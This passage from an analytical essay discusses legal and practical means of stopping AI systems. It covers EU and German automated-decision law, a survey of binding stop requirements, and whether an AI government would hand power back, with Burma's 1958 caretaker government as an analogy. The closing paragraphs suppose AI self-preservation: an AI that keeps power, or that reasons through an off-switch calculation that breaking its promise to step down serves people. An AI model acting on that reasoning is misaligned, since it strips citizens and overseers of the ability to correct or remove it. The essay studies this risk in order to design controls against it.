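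The GDPR seems to come closest to a general right to a human decision, but it makes a large exception for automated decisions authorised by legislation. Since 2017 German law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine when there is no reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can still object, and a human court can decide the dispute. The EU's Court of Justice made the GDPR rule harder to evade in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision.

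Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could start again. About 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI involved no stop, though the exact share is somewhat uncertain because two language models classified the incidents. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the usual obstacle in incidents involving physical harm or autonomous agents was a lack of technical means. In other incidents, it was usually the lack of someone with the legal authority to stop the system.

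These laws, and the Albanian court's ruling that technology cannot take over public powers, mainly help by making an AI government harder to create. They would not physically stop one already in power. EU institutions can also enforce European law from outside a member state. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges, and when Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. An AI government in a member state would have reason to comply if it needed those funds, but it could decide to do without them.

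### Would an AI hand power back?

People might give an AI power for a limited purpose and expect it to return that power later. In August 2026 a writer on AI safety argued that this is likely enough that humanity should keep its decision-making institutions in the meantime. On this view, parliaments and ministries would continue to exist so that people could take over again, and the first AI systems in charge should do as little as possible. They should use cautious methods to get people through the immediate danger, keep asking them what they value, and leave questions such as settling space until later.

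Keeping the institutions is sensible, but it isn't enough to ensure that people can govern again. A parliament can keep meeting long after its members have forgotten how to write a budget. People would also depend on the AI to return power, because they could no longer take it.

Burma tried something similar with its army in 1958, when Prime Minister U Nu, whose party had split, came under some pressure from officers and invited General Ne Win to form a caretaker government. Ne Win kept his promise in 1960, holding elections and handing power back to U Nu, who won them. But the army was still strong enough to seize power, and two years later Ne Win did so in a coup that began decades of military rule.

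A selfish AI would keep power if it gained more by ruling than by leaving. A well-meaning one would face the off-switch game again. Suppose that when it takes office it is 70% sure of its decisions and ministers err in 10% of cases, so it defers to them. After 30 years of success it is 99% sure, while the ministers, who have had little practice, err in 20% of cases. It would now defer only if they erred in less than 2%. It could sincerely conclude that keeping its promise to give up power would hurt the people it had promised, and that argument would seem stronger the longer it had governed well.

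Developers could train the system to keep its word even when it thought doing so was a mistake. In the shutdown experiments, most models obeyed a stop order that they could verify, which is mildly encouraging, but those models did not control a country. A promise would be more credible if people kept control of something the AI needed, such as its supply of chips and electricity, and kept an army that could enforce the deadline. Human staff could also take over a different ministry for one month every year, to find out whether people could still run it and whether the AI would really step aside. If the AI ever postponed the exercise, even for a good reason, that would be a warning, provided people still had the means to act on it.
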